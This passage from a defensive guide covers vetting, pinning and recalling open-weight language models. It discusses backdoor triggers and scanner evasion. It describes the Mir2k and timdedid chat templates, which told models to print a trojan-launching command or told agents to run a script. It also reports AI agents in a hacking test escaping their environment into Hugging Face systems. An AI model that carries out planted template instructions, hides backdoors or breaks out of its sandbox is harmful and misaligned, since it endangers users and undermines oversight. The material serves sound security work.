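Varying the circumstances is more useful than adding similar prompts. The date trigger in *SilentCall* fired almost every time, so a single task with the right date would very probably have exposed it. Thousands of tasks with earlier dates might have produced only a few uploads. Reviewers could run 20 tasks with each of 50 combinations of date, customer name, region and system instructions. These 1,000 runs would cover far more possible triggers than 1,000 tasks in one setting, but they would still miss an arbitrary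 phrase that only the attacker knows.

The insurer's model writes no code and uses no tools, so the 1,000 old letters and 50 letters with planted instructions cover most of what the insurer needs to test. Repeating 100 of the letters with different dates, regions and company names would take perhaps an hour. A coding agent with access to company systems needs the full test set and probably a trigger scanner.

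### How much a pass should count

Supporters of testing before deployment can point out that most unsuitable models aren't sabotaged. They make expensive mistakes, follow instructions in a stranger's email or write insecure code. A few days of testing will often reveal these faults, as the insurer found with its misfiled complaints. Such faults are probably much more common than backdoors, so the tests are worthwhile even if they never find a backdoor.

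Sceptics reply that passing a test is weak evidence that nobody has deliberately tampered with a model. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor of the kind used to test Microsoft's scanner. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such backdoors, so a model that passes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of having one. But nobody knows how common backdoors are, and the miss rate applies only to attackers who haven't prepared for the scanner. Khilar's method succeeded in all 14 ordinary cases but in neither of the two where the attacker trained against it.

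Both arguments are sound because they concern different dangers. Passing the tests can give reviewers confidence that the model does its ordinary work well enough, but it isn't a reason to remove the limits on what the model may do. The approval record should therefore state that reviewers found no trigger, not that the model has no backdoor. Reese and colleagues similarly recommend combining tests before deployment with filters, continuous monitoring and checks on the model's origin.

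Any doubt left after testing matters most when a model can act on other systems. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that examines each of a model's tool calls before it runs. The monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. All the malicious calls used the same command, so its performance against other attacks is unknown. But it only has to recognise a harmful action when the model attempts it, so reviewers don't have to find the trigger in advance.

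## Whether the approved model is the one that runs

Every check described so far examines files as they were on the day of the check. Three months later, the server may be running different files, or the same files in a program that researchers have since found to be unsafe. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. An approval does little to protect the server if people can change the model during that gap without the reviewers knowing.

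### How the gap opens

Publishers keep editing their repositories after release. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes edits to configuration files, such as new limits on text length, and to licence information. Most of these edits are harmless, but a new length limit could change how a model handles long letters, and new licence terms could invalidate the legal review.

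If an organisation's settings name a model without a version, the loader fetches the newest one, so updates arrive automatically. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, searched 200 open-source systems that use language models and found models without a fixed version ("unpinned" models) in 72 (36%). The figure includes hosted services, where the provider can change a model without changing its name, so the rate for downloaded models may be different. The 72 systems produced 2,472 alerts, about 34 each, so a team that pins its models may have to correct many lines of code.

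A model's name can also come to refer to someone else's files. Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's account name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the same account name and upload a model under the old name.

A swapped model is hardest to notice after a merger. Suppose a company transfers its models to its new owner's account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so customers' software keeps working. If the company then deletes its old account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's files without an error message.

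Saraf and Balassiano of Palo Alto Networks found that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing code to connect back to them, and gained access to the environments where the two services ran those models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could register. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose publishers have deleted their accounts. A publisher allowlist does not prevent this attack, because the attacker's account name matches the approved entry exactly.

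Staff can also convert or fine-tune an approved model, so the version that runs is no longer the one that was reviewed. A newly discovered flaw in the serving software can make the review out of date even if no file has changed.

| What happens after approval | Does the model's digest change? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone updates the repository | Yes | Load an internal copy of the approved version |
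| The settings ask for the newest version | Yes, after the next update | Name the exact commit |
| A stranger registers the publisher's old name | Yes, once the stranger uploads other files | Name the exact commit and keep an internal copy |
| Staff convert or fine-tune the model | Yes | Approve the new file separately |
| Researchers find a flaw in the serving software | No | Find the affected servers and update them |

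### The Mir2k models of November 2026

On 22 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account called Mir2k created 14 repositories. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), 12 were empty placeholders named after models that people expected soon. The other two offered GGUF copies of "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests. These files, uploaded on 22 and 24 November, each contained a Windows trojan that lets an attacker control the computer, steal saved passwords and watch through the webcam.

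At first the trojan had no way to start. Düzgün explains that a GGUF file's header gives the position of every block of weights, and that programs such as llama.cpp ignore anything outside those positions. Mir2k had put the trojan after the last block, so the models loaded and answered normally. Their chat templates were also clean.

*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k replaced both templates on 26 November and again about nine hours later. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Running the command would extract the trojan from the model file and start it, but loading the model alone would not.

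Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face that same day and found five malicious models. Two were Mir2k's. The other three came from an account called timdedid, and their templates tried to make AI agents download and run a script. By 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads, 1,946 of them for Mir2k's two. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, although Düzgün's headline refers to "victims". Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 28 November.

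Five malicious models in 3.27 million is about 1 in 655,000, or about 1 in 45,000 among the 226,310 repositories that held GGUF files. These rates are minimums. Düzgün's tool checks for suspicious templates and hidden data without running the model, so it would miss a backdoor in the weights. The scan also covered a single day, and Hugging Face had already removed many malicious repositories earlier in the year.

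An early review of a Mir2k model could have reached the wrong conclusion even if the reviewer had followed most of the usual steps.

| Check | On 25 November | After the change on 26 November |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the digest with the publisher's | Match | Match with the publisher's new digest, but not with the approved one |
| Run antivirus and pickle scanners | Probably no alert | No alert |
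| Read the chat template | Nothing suspicious | Instruction to print a command |
| Load the model and ask ordinary questions | Normal answers | Answers that begin with a command |
| Compare the file's length with its header | Unexplained extra data | Unexplained extra data |
| Look at the publisher's history | New account with 12 empty repositories | The same |

The length comparison is the most useful technical check in this case because it doesn't depend on recognising the trojan. Mir2k put about half a megabyte of filler after one copy of the trojan, which would defeat a scanner that reads only the end of the file, and compressed the other copy so that it no longer looked like a program. Neither trick hides the extra length. The safetensors loader makes this comparison itself and rejects a file with extra data, which is another reason for an organisation to make its own GGUF copies from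 safetensors files.

KIberblick also notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the hub's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. Many language models exceed that size, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the hub has scanned the main file.

If a team had approved and pinned a Mir2k model on 25 November, it would have had a dormant trojan in its registry, but its users would never have seen the command. A team that always loaded the newest version could have received the new template the next day. Because a GGUF file contains its own template, the change also altered the file's digest, so a digest check at loading would have stopped the new version from running.

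Reviewers should read the template in the downloaded file, not the one shown on the repository page. Pillar Security's *LLM backdoors at the inference level* warns that an attacker can make the page display a clean template while the file contains a different one.

### Hubs and internal stores as targets

In July 2026, AI agents broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's machines, then reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, but advised users to replace their access tokens.

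The agents were OpenAI models in an internal test of their hacking abilities. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that they exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, JFrog's package store, to get from the test environment to the internet. JFrog has since released a fix. OpenAI ran the store itself, so the flaws were not in Hugging Face's systems. Organisations should therefore treat both public hubs and their own internal stores as targets.

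### Keeping the approved version in place

The first step is to pin the model by naming its exact commit in the deployment settings. The University of Oxford also asks for the approved version to be recorded in the risk assessment and the model inventory. Git calculates a commit identifier from the repository's contents and history, so an attacker who registers an abandoned publisher name can't realistically give different files the old identifier. A request for the approved commit will then fail instead of loading the attacker's model.

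Saraf and Balassiano also recommend loading production models from an internal copy, which keeps the service running if the publisher deletes the original. At loading, the server should check the digests of the same copy it is about to open, and nobody should be able to write to that copy. Otherwise, someone could replace the file between the check and the load. For the insurer's 18 GB model, the check takes about 18 seconds if the disk can read 1 GB per second, which is a small delay for a server that restarts a few times a month.

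The list of approved digests needs to be stored on a different system from the models, under a different administrator's account. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the registry could replace a model and its digest together. Signing the list makes such tampering easier to detect. ThreatRoundup suggests giving llama.cpp a reviewed template to use instead of the one inside the GGUF file. This is a good precaution, but the template then needs its own entry in the list.

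Each derived file needs its own approval. If an engineer compresses an approved model, the record should include the tool's version and settings and the digests of both files. The publisher and licence reviews usually still apply, but reviewers have to repeat the scan and behaviour tests on the new file. Düzgün's tool can remove the surplus data from a GGUF file without changing its weights, but it does so by building a new file, which also needs approval. The tool first appeared on 27 November. KIberblick had not tested it and advises reading its code and running it in isolation.

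The organisation should also rescan stored models whenever detection rules improve. If the registry records which scanner version produced each result, the security team can list the models that haven't been scanned with the new rules. An organisation that approved GGUF files before November 2026 may never have compared their lengths with the lengths their headers imply. This check is quick even for very large files, because it needs only the header and the file size.

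Finally, the organisation needs an inventory of where each model runs, identified by its digest. Each entry should list the machine, owner, use, serving software and version, and the digest of any model this one was derived from. Staff will forget to update the inventory by hand, so the check at loading should add the digest, machine and time automatically. The software version matters because a flaw in a model server affects every model it runs.

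Automatic entries won't cover laptops and test machines that don't run the check, so the security team also has to search disks for model files and code for model names. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in default settings, example notebooks and documentation as well as in deployment code. Project records may be little help. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) tracked model changes through 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects and needed a new method to detect them by comparing one release with the next.

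### A recall from warning to shutdown

Suppose the insurer has used a release of its letter-sorting model for eight weeks when the laboratory behind the model announces that an attacker altered that release's weights. This example, including its times, is invented to show why the order of the steps matters.

1. At 9:00, the security reviewer confirms the warning on the laboratory's own website, because a forged recall could trick the insurer into installing a malicious replacement. The reviewer copies the affected commit and digests.
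2. At 9:10, the reviewer searches the inventory and finds the model on two claims servers. A search for its descendants finds a fine-tuned version in the marketing department and a GGUF copy on an engineer's laptop. The laboratory's digests would not have matched either of these.
3. At 9:20, the reviewer removes all three digests from the approved list and blocks the release at the internal proxy. This has to happen before the shutdown, or the cluster might restart the model automatically. It doesn't stop the servers that are already running, because the checks apply only when a server starts.
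4. At 9:25, the head of claims operations returns to sorting by hand, and the team stops sending letters to the model.
5. At 9:35, the team disconnects the claims servers from the network, saves the logs and model files as evidence, and stops the servers. It does the same in marketing at 9:50. The engineer is on holiday, so the security team blocks the laptop from the company network.
6. At 10:00, the reviewer checks the running programs on each machine and confirms that none of the three versions is still active.

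The insurer then has to deal with the letters the model has already sorted, about 24,000 at 3,000 a week. Staff should first check those it filed as general correspondence, since these may include complaints. The insurer also shouldn't return to an older version of the model until the laboratory confirms that the attacker didn't alter it too.

Responding to a trojan takes more care than responding to altered weights. If a Mir2k trojan may have run, KIberblick advises disconnecting the computer but leaving the trojan's process running, because ending it makes Windows crash. Staff should change passwords from a clean device, preserve evidence, and then reinstall the system. They should find out quickly whether data protection law requires them to report the incident. Finding none of the trojan's known traces doesn't prove that it never ran.

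A recall should cover every source of models, not only the hub named in the warning. On 29 November, KIberblick found a copy of one of the timdedid models on Ollama, another model hub, by matching the digest in its listing to the one Düzgün had published. But searching by digest finds only exact copies. The Mir2k files with clean templates contain the same trojan as the later ones but have different digests, so a search for the later digests would miss them. The team should therefore also search by repository name and run the new detection rules on stored files.

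### When pinning preserves a known flaw

The main objection to pinning is that a pinned version keeps its known flaws. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how projects' packages would change over 12 months in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Projects that pinned only the packages they named directly had more outdated and vulnerable packages. Surprisingly, in projects with at least 498 packages, this could even increase exposure to malicious updates, because the pinned packages brought in others whose versions could still change. The way npm resolves versions made the problem worse.

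This is good evidence about software packages, but it applies less well to models. An organisation can usually put all of a model's files in one folder and pin them together. Publishers also seldom repair flaws in weights the way developers patch programs. The model server is much more like the projects in the study, because it relies on many libraries and its developers regularly fix security flaws. An organisation should therefore keep the same version of a model until it has a reason to change it, but update the server on a regular schedule.

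The server's developers can use a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package, including the indirect ones. This closes the gap that He and colleagues found in pinning only direct packages. When a fix is released, the team makes a new lock file, tests the server and replaces the old version everywhere.

The organisation should set a deadline for such fixes, perhaps two days for a flaw that lets attackers run code and a month for minor ones. Two days is demanding but possible. According to JFrog, OpenAI was running a fully patched Artifactory less than two days after the first security event in July, though it had JFrog's direct help. JFrog adds that updates take more effort on self-hosted systems than on its cloud service. This is plausible, but the claim also helps JFrog sell that service. If the team can't meet the deadline, it should restrict access to the server or take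 it offline.

New model releases are rarely urgent, and waiting to download them can be safer. Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k repositories within six days of the first upload, so a rule of waiting a week before downloading a new release would have kept both models out, even without a scanner. The rule relies on somebody else finding the problem during that week, and wouldn't help against a backdoor that stays hidden for months. Urgent fixes to the serving software should be exempt.
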